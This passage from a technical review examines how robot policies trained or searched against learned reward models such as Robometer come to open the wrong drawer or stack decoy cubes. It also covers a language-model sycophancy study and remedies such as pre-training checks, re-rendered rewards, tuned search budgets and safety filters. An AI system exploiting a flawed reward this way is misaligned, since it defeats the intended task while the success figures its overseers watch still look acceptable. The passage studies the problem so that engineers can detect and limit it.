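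The recipe that Liang and colleagues recommend for reinforcement learning with Robometer subtracts one point per time step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the episode when the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer episodes, the probability passed 0.6 in 89 percent of wrong-object failures but only 73 percent of successes. It also did so earlier in the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 in the successes, so opening the wrong drawer reduced the robot's time penalty.

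In a second study, on another cabinet layout, the robot mostly learned to open a drawer without reliably learning which one. The starting policy already had some training against both reward models. Luo and colleagues compared each test episode before and after five Robometer runs. Among episodes where the robot had opened neither drawer far enough, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 episodes went from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 went the other way.

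Some of the damage also does not show up in the success rate. In about half of the additional successes over the eight Robometer runs on the first layout, the robot also pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 millimetres. Successes without that side effect rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the true reward.

### The same policies on a real arm

The team then ran the policies on a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint robot arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one at full scale. They trained the policies entirely in simulation and did no further training on the robot. Each row covers 120 trials:

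| Policy (trained in simulation, tested on a real arm) | Success (%) | Wrong-object failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on the true drawer opening | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The gap of 14.2 points between the two trained groups has a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 points, so its size is quite uncertain. Its direction is much clearer, because each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often (9, 11 and 9 times in 40 trials each) than any of the three control policies (3, 5 and 4 times).

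This shows that a habit learned in simulation carries over to a real robot. It doesn't show what Robometer would do as the reward for training on real camera images, but there is a hint. When Luo and colleagues scored the videos of the untrained policy's real trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures 0.59 on average and successes 0.34. (There were only 10 of the former and 13 of the latter.)

Liang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about their own reward model, Robometer, after using DSRL to improve π0 on a real arm. On a single-stage task, success rose from 20 to 85 percent with Robometer and to 55 percent with the smaller RoboReward model, which often gave top scores to errors such as picking up the wrong object. They report that training with Robometer taught the robot to avoid moving the wrong object.

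Both results may well be right. In the *CriticHack* stacking task, described below, Robometer gave low scores of 0.12 to 0.17 when the robot stacked a blue cube instead of a red one. When the wrong cube was nearly the same red, it gave 0.52 to 0.67. Robometer can apparently tell objects apart by an obvious colour difference, but not by a slight one or by words like "middle" and "upper".

### Why accuracy and rising success missed it

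Before training, an engineer would probably test whether the reward model scores successes above failures. Robometer passes that test, at 85 percent on the untrained policy's attempts, even though it hardly beats chance against wrong-object failures. The overall accuracy A is a weighted average:

A = λ · A_W + (1 − λ) · A_N,

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures, A_W is the accuracy against those, and A_N is the accuracy against all other failures. Here λ is 0.17, A_W is 0.539 and A_N is 0.914.

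Because λ is so small, A hardly depends on A_W. If every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, A would still have been 0.76.

The team also rescored a set of attempts with the instruction changed. Under "pick up the cup", nearly every score fell to about 0.01, so Robometer does use the instruction. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer attempts higher, by a small margin. Both models' training data included mismatched instructions and videos, but Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot does the right action to the wrong object in the same scene.

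An engineer watching the success rate during training would see it rise from 17 to about 27 percent. It would have risen about four points more under the true reward, but that comparison is available only in simulation, so the only way to notice the problem elsewhere is to count wrong-object failures separately.

### When optimization makes an outcome more common

The reward-tilted distribution explains why both outcomes grew. Tilting multiplies the probability of each whole attempt by exp(r/β) and rescales. Adding up all the attempts that end in outcome c gives

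p_β(c) = p₀(c) · E₀[exp(r/β) | c] / E₀[exp(r/β)],

where E₀ is an average over the base policy's attempts. Under weak optimization, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Then

p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β],

where r̄_c is the mean reward of outcome c and r̄ the mean reward of all attempts. An outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean. Whether it scores higher than success doesn't matter.

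On the first drawer layout, Robometer's mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. With β = 2, the formula raises success from 17 to about 20 percent and wrong-object failures from 14 to about 16 percent. Both increase as the remaining failures, which have a mean reward of only about 0.18, become less common.

Under strong optimization, by contrast, exp(r/β) gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring outcomes. If those are wrong-object failures, they eventually displace successes, as in the three-outcome example.

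The formula assumes that optimization only reweights what the policy already does, but fine-tuning can also create new behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested the formula by reweighting the untrained policy's attempts until the mean reward matched what training had reached. It predicted the direction of changes better than their size. For Robometer on the first layout, it predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, and the eight runs averaged increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points. For a classifier reward that was trained on simulator labels and scored wrong-object failures low, it predicted 33 points more success, but the measured gain was 16.

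Training less doesn't avoid the problem either. At the four checkpoints on the second layout, wrong-object failures were up by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, and success was up by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points.

### Which attempts compete

The stacking task shows why the overall mean isn't always the right comparison. A simulated robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The untrained policy chose mainly by position. When the team swapped the two cubes, it usually went to the same place and stacked the other cube. Wrong-object stacks therefore replace correct ones, and they become more common if they score higher than correct stacks.

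Robometer happened to prefer stacks made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues used this to make a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

- With the red cube in the first position and a near-red decoy in the second, training should favour the decoy. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent.
- With the two cubes swapped, training should favour the red cube. Wrong-object stacks fell from 18 percent to zero.
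- With the red cube first and training on both near-red and blue decoys, the low scores for blue stacks should tip the balance toward the red cube. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18 percent to zero.

Success rose above 80 percent in the last two arrangements. In the swapped one, the robot probably learned to go to a position that happened to hold the right cube. Testing only that arrangement would have made Robometer look excellent.

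Training on true success removed the wrong-object stacks in all three.

### A check before training

The rule leads to a test that needs no training run:

1. Run the untrained policy on the test episodes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

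This required 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person would have to label the videos, which is practical for a few hundred.

| Study (simulation) | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, competing attempts | Wrong-object failures before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14 → 25 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14 → 26 |
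| Drawer, Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14 → 25 |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17 → 20 |
| Stacking, red cube first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20 → 69 |
| Stacking, cubes swapped | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18 → 0 |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | 18 → 0 |

The check was right in all seven studies, although the team applied it to the two plain Robometer drawer studies only after training. It does little to predict how large the harm will be. The recipe's margin of 0.07 and Robometer's margin of 0.29 came with the same increase, partly because the recipe's scores cover a much narrower range.

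Step 4 also takes judgment. In the swapped stacking arrangement, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52, while all attempts averaged 0.34. Comparing these two averages would have led someone to predict that wrong-object stacks would become more common, but they disappeared. To choose the right comparison, the team had to know that the policy picks cubes by position. The check is also limited to failures that somebody has already defined.

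### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward in simulation. A wrong-object failure gets its score from the movement of an object that the instruction doesn't name, so they remove that movement from the frames Robometer scores. After each attempt, the system restores the saved simulator state for each of the eight frames, puts the unnamed objects back where they started, and renders the frames again. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the edited frames show the drawer closed and the robot pulling at nothing.

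This method needs no labels and no change to Robometer. On the first drawer layout, the mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the edited frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same as training on the true reward. In the stacking arrangement that had reached 69 percent, three runs ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the ordinary Robometer policies.

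In a control that rendered the frames again without moving anything back, there were 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 episodes, so the procedure's effect comes from the reset. A second control used a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. The drawer policy's successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 under this rule, because nearly all of the original successes had nudged another drawer slightly and so lost their reward too.

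The repair removes the reward for disturbing other objects but doesn't penalize the disturbance. It also assumes that the task involves only the named objects, which is false if the robot has to move a box out of the way first. It needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene, so it wouldn't work directly on ordinary camera images.

### From training to search

Everything so far involves changing the policy's weights. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the same mean-reward condition for language models, where the unwanted outcome is an answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They also derived a version for best-of-N. Let U be the share of the base policy's samples that score no higher than a given sample, and let g be 1 for the unwanted outcome and 0 otherwise. Choosing the best of N changes the frequency of that outcome by

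N · Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹),

where Cov is the covariance over the base policy's samples. The unwanted outcome grows if its average Uᴺ⁻¹ is higher than that of the other samples. For N = 2 this compares average ranks, and as N grows, only the top ranks count.

Their experiment, which was outside robotics, agreed with the theory. They sorted prompts by whether a reward model gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with a false belief or to answers that corrected it. As N grew, best-of-N made agreement more common in the first group and less common in the second.

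The drawer figures allow a rough estimate for a robot. Suppose wrong-object failures outscore other failures as often as successes do, 91 percent of the time. They outscore successes 46 percent of the time. If a search picked the higher-scored of two random attempts by the untrained policy, it would pick a wrong-object failure with probability

0.141² + 2 · 0.141 · (0.172 · 0.461 + 0.688 · 0.914) ≈ 0.22,

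up from 0.14. Success would go from 0.17 to 0.27. This is arithmetic, not an experiment, and it chooses among whole attempts, which a real robot could do only with a very good world model.

For larger N, the highest-scoring attempts matter. In the second-layout study, the team scored 20,992 attempts by the starting policy and by policies from various stages of training. Of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores, 13 were wrong-object failures and 3 were successes.

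### A frozen policy and 24 noise sequences

The nearest experimental evidence on search comes from the selector that Luo and colleagues trained to pick one of 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen diffusion policy. It can only choose among things the policy already does. On the drawer task, five runs against Robometer gave these pooled results over 224 test episodes:

| Selector (simulation) | Success (%) | Wrong-object failures (%) |
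|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all 24 sequences equally likely | 19 | 18 |
| Trained on Robometer | 7 | 83 |
| Trained on true task completion | 77 | 4 |

The frozen policy could open the correct drawer most of the time. Given the wrong reward, the same selection procedure chose noise that made the policy open the wrong drawer. The selector concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, which is the strong optimization described above. In this case the success rate fell, so anyone monitoring it would have noticed.

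Across both tasks, 11 of the 20 selectors the team trained on learned rewards significantly increased wrong-object failures. On the drawer task, all five selectors trained with Robometer did, but none of the six trained with LIV, an older model that compares the final image with the instruction. On stacking, all four LIV selectors stacked more blue decoys but not more near-red ones. Two of the five Robometer selectors stacked more near-red decoys, and none stacked more blue ones. Which objects a robot confuses therefore depends on the scorer as well as the scene. The 11-in-20 rate describes these tasks and rewards, not manipulation in general.

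Across 26 combinations of run and decoy, the tilting formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures. The team set β in each case from the reward gain that training had reached, so the formula predicted how that gain would divide among outcomes but not its size.

A trained selector learns from many completed attempts and then repeats the choices that led to high rewards, whereas a search draws new candidates at each decision and must score them before the robot moves. On the drawer task, the selector chooses once per episode, without using the image. A search on the same policy could choose again at each of 75 decisions, which would give it more chances to go wrong and to recover.

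The scores also differ, because Robometer rated images of what the robot had actually done, whereas a search relies on a value function or predicted images, which have their own errors. The selector also in effect averages each sequence's score over many attempts, which cancels random errors but leaves the systematic preference for a wrong drawer. Best-of-N is affected by both. The 83 percent figure therefore can't be applied to V-GPS or GPC-RANK, but the finding that an unchanged policy offers enough choice for a wrong reward to do serious harm still applies to them.

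### Does staying close to demonstrated behaviour help?

A common argument for sampling is that the candidates come from a policy trained on sensible behaviour, so a faulty scorer can't lead the robot far from such behaviour. *SWAP* (2026) makes a version of this argument for its collision-avoidance system for humanoid robots, which picks the highest-scoring of N trajectories from a diffusion policy. The paper argues that this avoids the unfamiliar, distorted motions that gradient guidance can produce.

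The argument holds for errors like those on Tian's Wall task, where the oversized actions that misled the planner would hardly ever appear among a good policy's samples. But opening the upper drawer is a smooth, competent movement that the untrained policy already made in 14 percent of episodes. In the stacking task, half of the 48 demonstrations used to train the policy show the robot stacking the decoy.

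A limit on KL divergence gives little protection here, as in the three-outcome example. A policy that always opens the wrong drawer could diverge from the untrained policy by as little as ln(1/0.141) = 1.96 nats per episode. Choosing the best of 20 whole attempts can produce a divergence of up to 2.05 nats, so a limit loose enough to allow that search would also allow the wrong-drawer policy.

Choosing among a policy's outputs can also produce behavior unlike the demonstrators'. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that a diffusion policy reproduces the demonstrated mix of actions only if its starting noise is random. If the noise is chosen another way, the mix can change completely, as it did with the 24 sequences.

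Favouring actions close to successful demonstrations of the current instruction might help more, since this is a much stronger condition than closeness to the policy's usual behaviour. The scorer that Hiratsuka and colleagues use learned to give higher scores to candidates near the recorded actions of successful episodes. If those recordings show the robot reaching for the middle drawer in the same scene, a reach toward the upper one should score lower. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on wrong-object failures, and it would fail with recordings like the stacking ones if they were all labelled as successes.

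### Predicted reward without success

In the main drawer experiments, success rose along with the failures, but in other cases it may not rise at all. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot arm must pick up a ring-shaped nut and fit it over a peg. The reward came from a vision-language model that judged from the video and the instruction whether the task was complete. Over five training runs, the policy collected increasing reward but never completed the task.

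The reward model tended to classify attempts as successful too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the nut. The policy could therefore earn the reward by picking up the nut, which is easier than fitting it over a peg. The robot handled the right object but didn't finish the task. There were no real successes to reinforce, and under the mean-reward rule, unfinished attempts with the nut in the gripper became more common because they outscored the rest.

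Gumbsch and colleagues support this explanation with experiments that changed only the wording of the instruction. A second vision-language model rewrote the instruction until the first model stopped accepting unfinished demonstrations. Policies trained with the new wording generally did better on the simulated tasks. The success rate of a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot was 20 percent higher with the rewritten instruction after about 100 episodes.

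An engineer who measured true success would notice the Assemble-Nut failure immediately, but the drawer failure is harder to catch because the success rate looks good.

### Search and training on the same wrong reward

To test fairly whether search or training exploits a wrong reward more, a study would use the same base policy and faulty reward for both, then compare wrong-object failures at the same KL divergence or the same gain in reward. Such a study would be useful, but none appears to have been published for manipulation as of October 2026.

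The two halves of *CriticHack* come closest, and they can't settle it. Both include Robometer training on the drawer task with the same diffusion network:

| Robometer, drawer task, second layout (simulation) | Gain in Robometer score | Change in wrong-object failures (points) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole denoising network | 0.06 | +4 | 2.15 per decision |
| Training a selector over 24 noise sequences | 0.31 to 0.49 | +47 to +75 | 2.07 per episode |

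The selector's seemingly far worse result came with a score increase at least five times as large as the fine-tuned policy's. The two methods' similar-looking KL figures aren't equivalent either, because the fine-tuned policy's is per decision and adds up to about 160 nats over an episode's 75 decisions. That total also includes changes in the intermediate denoising steps, some of which may not affect the robot's movement. Both methods involve training, so even a matched comparison between them would leave out fresh search.

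The evidence from language models is only indirect. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier findings that best-of-N often achieves a better win rate than reinforcement learning for a given KL divergence. A win rate is how often a judge prefers the new output to the original model's, so it measures benefit, not how far a method follows a scorer's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues found that a model agreed with false beliefs more often after PPO training, and that best-of-N had the same effect on some prompts, but they didn't match the two methods for KL divergence or reward gain. Gao's team found the two methods much more alike at equal proxy score than at equal KL divergence, so which one follows a scorer's mistakes further may depend on what the experimenter holds equal.

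Luo's drawer task would suit the missing experiment. The simulator can play out each candidate to the end of the episode and pass the images to Robometer, so the search wouldn't need a separate world model. The experimenter could raise the number of candidates, N, until the mean Robometer score matched that of a fine-tuned policy, and then compare how often each method opened the wrong drawer.

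## Ways to limit exploitation of a wrong score

The best remedy for a wrong score is a better scorer, but every learned scorer makes some mistakes, and a search tends to find them. Conservative value functions, the round-trip check, the check before training and the re-rendered reward each address a fairly specific source of error. More general remedies are meant to limit the damage even when the scorer's mistakes aren't known in advance.

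### Searching less hard

The cheapest remedy is to score fewer candidates. Choosing the number well requires some true outcomes. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. It takes a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards, and replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. It then finds the N for which

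∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u. The left side is the rate at which best-of-N's expected true reward changes with N, so it reaches zero where extra candidates stop helping. The same idea works for the β of softmax selection.

The tests were on language models. In one, the proxy agreed with the true reward except among the top-scoring 5 percent of 60,000 responses, which it ranked in reverse. From about 50 samples onward, softmax selection with a tuned β gave a true reward 10 percent higher than best-of-N. In another test, small proxies were trained on the judgements of a larger reward model, and tuning found the peak of the true reward before it declined. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was no search.

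The true reward can have more than one turning point as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that it has at most one for any true reward. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of candidates succeed, the next 40 percent fail, the next 9 percent succeed and the top 1 percent fail. Best-of-N then succeeds 59 percent of the time with one candidate, 37 percent with three, 70 percent with 20 and 37 percent with 100. Few real scorers are this odd, but an engineer should try several values of N rather than assume the first peak is the only one.

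For whole attempts by a robot, one labelled set gives an estimate for every N. Sort M attempts by score. The attempt in position i from the bottom is the best of N random ones with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up these probabilities over the successful attempts estimates the success rate. For large N, the estimate depends on very few attempts. With M = 512 and N = 50, the ten highest-scoring attempts carry nearly two thirds of the weight. The formula also doesn't apply to a search that chooses again at every decision, because each choice changes what the robot sees next.

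The true outcome has to account for how bad each failure is. In the three-outcome drawer example, using seven candidates gave the highest success rate, 56 percent, but the robot opened the wrong drawer 30 percent of the time. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, the best choice is four candidates, with which the robot succeeds 50 percent of the time and opens the wrong drawer 19 percent of the time.

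A softer choice among the candidates also reduces the pressure, although softmax weights can still strongly favor the highest-scoring ones. Hiratsuka and colleagues use these weights to average the candidates and execute the result on their simulated robot, but they first rescale the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 within each set. With their temperature of 0.3, a candidate one standard deviation above another gets 28 times its weight. The rescaling also applies the same pressure when the original scores were nearly equal, which is when their order is least reliable.

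Particle resampling can use tempering, as P3 does. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, multiply the reward by a factor λ that rises from 0 at the start of denoising to 1 at the end. If the proposals come from the base policy, the weight at each step is

exp((λ_new · r_new − λ_old · r_old)/β).

A small λ keeps the unreliable early estimates from eliminating good particles. The team proves that tempering never raises the upper bound on the method's sampling error when there are many particles. In image generation, the method matched or beat fine-tuning on the target score, and its images were more varied and scored better on rewards it hadn't optimized. Its proposals also used the reward's gradient, so these results don't show how well tempering would work without it.

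Tempering makes the sampler more accurate but doesn't change its target. Since λ ends at 1, the final samples should still follow the ordinary reward-tilted distribution. In the drawer example with β = 0.05, a perfect sampler opens the wrong drawer 65 percent of the time, whatever schedule λ follows. Lowering the pressure also has limits. In Luo's drawer experiments, no setting raised success without also raising wrong-object failures, even at the earliest training checkpoint.

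### Preferring familiar actions

Scorers are often least reliable on actions unlike their training data. Anti-exploration penalizes unfamiliar actions, whereas an exploration bonus in reinforcement learning rewards them so that the robot tries them. *Steering Vision-Language-Action Models as Anti-Exploration* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies anti-exploration at run time with TACO, which samples several action chunks and executes the one with the highest pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the training data contain something similar.

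TACO's estimator is a coin-flip network. For every training example, TACO draws a list of random values, each +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them. If an example occurs n times, the best prediction is the average of its n lists, and the square of each entry in that average has an expected value of 1/n. A small output therefore indicates a familiar action, and the inverse of the mean squared output estimates n. The network also gives estimates for actions that never occur exactly in the data.

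The idea suits policies fine-tuned on mixed demonstrations. Yang and colleagues argue that such policies keep some habits that are unrelated to success, left over from pretraining and clumsy demonstrations, and that an unlucky noise sample can trigger one. They report that when a real robot tried to pick up a marker, π0 alone often hesitated at the grasp and failed, while π0 with TACO did not hesitate. A summary posted with *Steering Vision-Language-Action Models as Anti-Exploration* gives a 16 percent gain in real-world success.

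A pseudo-count doesn't measure whether an action follows the instruction. Half of the demonstrations in Luo's stacking task stack the decoy, so even a perfect pseudo-count would be as high for the wrong stack as for the right one. It would help only if it counted actions separately for each instruction and the demonstrations for that instruction were correct. Preferring common actions also penalizes a rare action when it is the only good one.

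An ensemble looks for unfamiliar inputs in another way. Several scorers, trained separately, rate each candidate, and the search uses their lowest score or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. If each scorer's error has variance W and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of K scorers is

W · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

If the scorers' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the error variance by 40 percent, and no number of scorers reduces it by more than half. Khalaf and colleagues describe the results of ensembles and similar remedies in language models as mixed. On Tian's simulated Wall task, penalizing disagreement among world models helped, but much less than correcting the training data did.

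An ensemble does not catch mistakes that all its members make. Robometer and RoboReward-8B were trained differently, yet both gave above-average scores to drawer failures involving the wrong object, so taking the lower of the two scores would probably not have helped much.

Pessimistic best-of-N tries to account for the scorer's error without a second scorer. Khalaf's paper cites a proof by Huang, Block and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), that best-of-N exploits a wrong reward when N is large. The case for pessimism is short. Let s be the score, r the true reward and ε² the scorer's average squared error on samples from the base policy. For a new distribution q, write w(a) = q(a)/p₀(a). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

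|E_q[s] − E_q[r]| ≤ ε · √(E₀[w²]),

where E₀ is an average over the base policy's samples. Subtracting the right side from the expected score gives a reward that q is sure to reach. A search that maximizes this guaranteed reward does at most 2ε · √(E₀[w²]) worse than any competing distribution, with w computed for the competitor.

The guarantee is useful only if the scorer is accurate on the policy's ordinary samples and the policy proposes good actions often enough. If a policy succeeds 20 percent of the time, reweighting its samples so that it always succeeds requires w = 5 on successes, so √(E₀[w²]) = √5 ≈ 2.24. With ε = 0.05, pessimism guarantees at least 78 percent success. But if 14 percent of attempts are wrong-object failures and the scorer overrates them by 0.6, that error alone brings ε to at least 0.22, and the guaranteed success rate falls to zero.

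Penalizing E₀[w²] can still help where the guarantee is empty. Maximizing the expected score minus (β/2) · E₀[w²] leads to the rule

w(a) = max(0, s(a) − θ)/β,

with θ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The weights grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so a slightly overrated action gains less. In the drawer example, the best setting of each rule gives these results:

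| Rule in the three-outcome example | Success (%) | Wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 20 | 5 |
| Best-of-7 | 56 | 30 |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.12 | 59 | 34 |
| Linear weights, β = 0.105 | 76 | 24 |

The last two rows assume unlimited samples. The linear rule gives no weight to attempts that open nothing and only 1.25 times as much weight to an upper-drawer attempt as to a correct one. It still needs a sensible β, because success falls to 60 percent at β = 0.02, and at β = 0.005 the robot opens only the upper drawer.

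### Searching only when it helps

A fixed N applies the same pressure at every decision, including those that the policy would get right anyway. Li, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *ELASTIC*, train a small network to decide how much computation to spend. After each denoising step, it chooses how far to advance each candidate or drops the candidate for good. Its reward is

Q − a · L − b · (P − 1),

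where Q is a learned estimate of the executed action's return, L the number of denoising steps of the slowest candidate, P the average number of active candidates, and a and b the prices of steps and extra candidates.

In simulated manipulation tasks, ELASTIC did better than fixed schedules that used the same average computation. On a real robot with π0.5, it matched the success rate of best-of-10 and reduced latency by 34 percent.

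ELASTIC is designed for speed, but penalizing each extra candidate also limits over-optimization. In the drawer example, with a penalty of 0.03 per extra candidate (one of the values that Li and colleagues used), a search that stopped when the expected gain in score fell below the penalty would stop at five candidates and succeed 54 percent of the time, close to the best possible for best-of-N. With a penalty of 0.001, it would go on to 32 candidates and succeed only 19 percent of the time. This protection is accidental, since the penalty reflects computing time, not the scorer's accuracy. ELASTIC also uses the same Q to train the network and pick the final action, so the network could learn to search longest in situations where search finds overrated actions.

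*RL²-VLA* (Tan, Shailesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a failure detector to decide when to steer. The method averages the flow velocity of π0 with that of a small policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same recorded data. This makes the candidates more varied than π0's own. To see when variety helps, the team took the 1,024 recorded situations where π0's action error was largest and the 1,024 where it was smallest. An oracle then chose the candidate closest to the human's action.

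The new steering reduced π0's error more than any other method tested in situations where that error had been large, but it was among the worst methods where π0 had been accurate. In those situations, it did worse than rephrasing the instruction. Part of this contrast comes from how the team chose the situations, because π0 is hard to improve on in cases picked for its accuracy. Still, extra variety could do harm even when an oracle made the choice.

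The full system therefore follows π0 until the detector predicts a failure. Tan and colleagues report success rates up to 17.3 percent above the best competing method on unfamiliar simulated tasks, and 17.5 percent above it on average on a real arm. When the real arm had to put a roll of tape in a toolbox, constant steering disrupted its approach to the tape. The adaptive version let π0 reach for the tape unsteered, then steered the arm high enough to clear the side of the box.

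Such a switch avoids unnecessary searches, but it doesn't improve the scorer when the search does run. The detector can also miss a failure, because a smooth reach for the wrong drawer may look exactly like a policy that is doing well. The search then stays off, so it at least doesn't make the error more common.

### Capping the correction

Another remedy limits how far the correction can move an action. In TraceFlow, Zhang and colleagues keep a bank of past attempts, each labelled only as a success or a failure. At each decision, the system retrieves the actions that followed similar moments in earlier attempts. During denoising, it pushes the new chunk toward the retrieved successful actions and away from the failed ones. A cap keeps the push below a fixed fraction of the policy's own velocity:

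‖push‖ ≤ κ · ‖v‖.

The push also fades to zero before the last denoising steps, so the policy alone determines the fine details of contact and placement. The method doesn't need the reward's gradient because it builds its own smooth function around the stored actions.

The cap matters a great deal. In one simulated comparison, the base policy succeeded 56.75 percent of the time, the uncapped push 24.25 percent and the capped push 57.75 percent. There, the cap mostly prevented harm. TraceFlow helped much more on tasks where the robot had confused the order of steps:

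| Ordered packing of three fruits (real robot, 50 trials each) | Successes | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 21 | 20 |
| TraceFlow | 39 | 2 |
| TraceFlow after adding its own attempts to the bank | 47 | 0 |

Packing the right fruit at the wrong time resembles a wrong-object failure because in both cases the robot competently makes a movement that the task doesn't call for. The fruit-packing result is some of the best evidence that labelled failures can suppress a named mistake. Results in simulation were mixed. With settings chosen separately for each group of tasks, success rose from 78.9 to 91.5 percent on tasks about sequence but fell by 1.1 points on tasks about counting and 1.4 points on tasks about hidden objects. The average over all 26 long tasks hardly changed (34.9 to 35.0 percent). Adding more attempts to the bank helped for a few rounds at most, and every version peaked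 before the tenth round.

A small push can still cause a large change in behaviour. If the half-finished chunk lies between a reach for one drawer and a reach for the other, a slight push early on can decide which drawer the robot opens, because the policy's own velocity then carries the chunk the rest of the way. The cap also doesn't protect against wrong labels. If a learned reward model classified wrong-drawer episodes as successes, TraceFlow would push toward them.

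### Watching the prediction error

Searches that use a world model can check their predictions against what happens next. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, do this in a safety filter, a program that replaces the policy's action when it predicts danger. After each action, the filter does the following:

1. Compare the features that the world model predicted with those that it infers from the new camera image. The distance between them is the prediction error e.
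2. Update a radius q from recent errors, so that only a chosen share α of future errors should exceed it.
3. Predict the result of the policy's next action, and find the lowest safety value among all points within q of the prediction.
4. If that value is below a threshold, execute a safe action instead.

The filter is conservative when the model's recent predictions have been wrong and does not change the policy's actions when they have been accurate. A maximum radius, set from recorded trajectories, excludes implausible possibilities. The filter starts at this maximum when it has few observations.

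In one simulation, a car entered a slippery region where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictions of several networks still agreed, so a filter based on their disagreement did not respond, and the car crashed. The measured prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the region, and when the new filter was used instead, it steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal report that their filter also reduced failures with a simulated Franka arm and on real hardware, and that the robots still completed their tasks.

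A theorem bounds the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius. With a chosen probability, the share is at most α plus a calibration allowance plus

(max(α, 1 − α) + η)/(T · η),

where T is the number of steps and η controls how quickly the filter adapts. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, this last term is 0.06 for 300 steps but 0.63 for 30, so the bound is of little use for short episodes. It also assumes that the new trajectory is statistically like those used to set the maximum radius. A sudden change such as the slippery region breaks that assumption, although the filter may still work well in practice, as it did there.

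During run-time search, a planner could score each candidate by its worst outcome within the current radius. This would make the planner more cautious when the world model is unreliable, but it would not help when the model is reliable and the reward is wrong. If the model correctly predicts that the upper drawer will open, the prediction error is zero, and the scorer still gives the result a high score.

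### Measuring several search budgets

Since every remedy misses some mistakes, an engineer has to measure true success and named failures, not only the proxy score, as the search gets longer. A useful test goes like this:

1. Name the failures that matter before testing, such as acting on the wrong object, stopping early, doing steps in the wrong order or disturbing something else.
2. Decide how to label them without using the scorer. In simulation, the object positions are enough. On a real robot, a person can watch the videos.
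3. Choose several budgets, for example 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates, and use the same starting scenes for each.
4. Run complete episodes, since errors that look negligible at one decision can add up.
5. For every budget, record the mean proxy score, the true success rate, the rate of each named failure and the time per decision.
6. Choose the budget with the best true outcome after counting the cost of the failures, then confirm it on scenes that played no part in the choice.

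If the proxy score rises while the success rate falls, the search is over-optimizing the proxy. If the proxy score falls, the search algorithm may be at fault. If the success rate and a specific type of failure both increase, as in Luo's drawer experiments, the engineer has to decide whether to accept the extra failures or repair the scorer.

Detecting rare failures takes many episodes. If 100 episodes contain no wrong-object failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). The test also has to be repeated when the policy, scorer, world model or type of scene changes, because any of these can move the peak.

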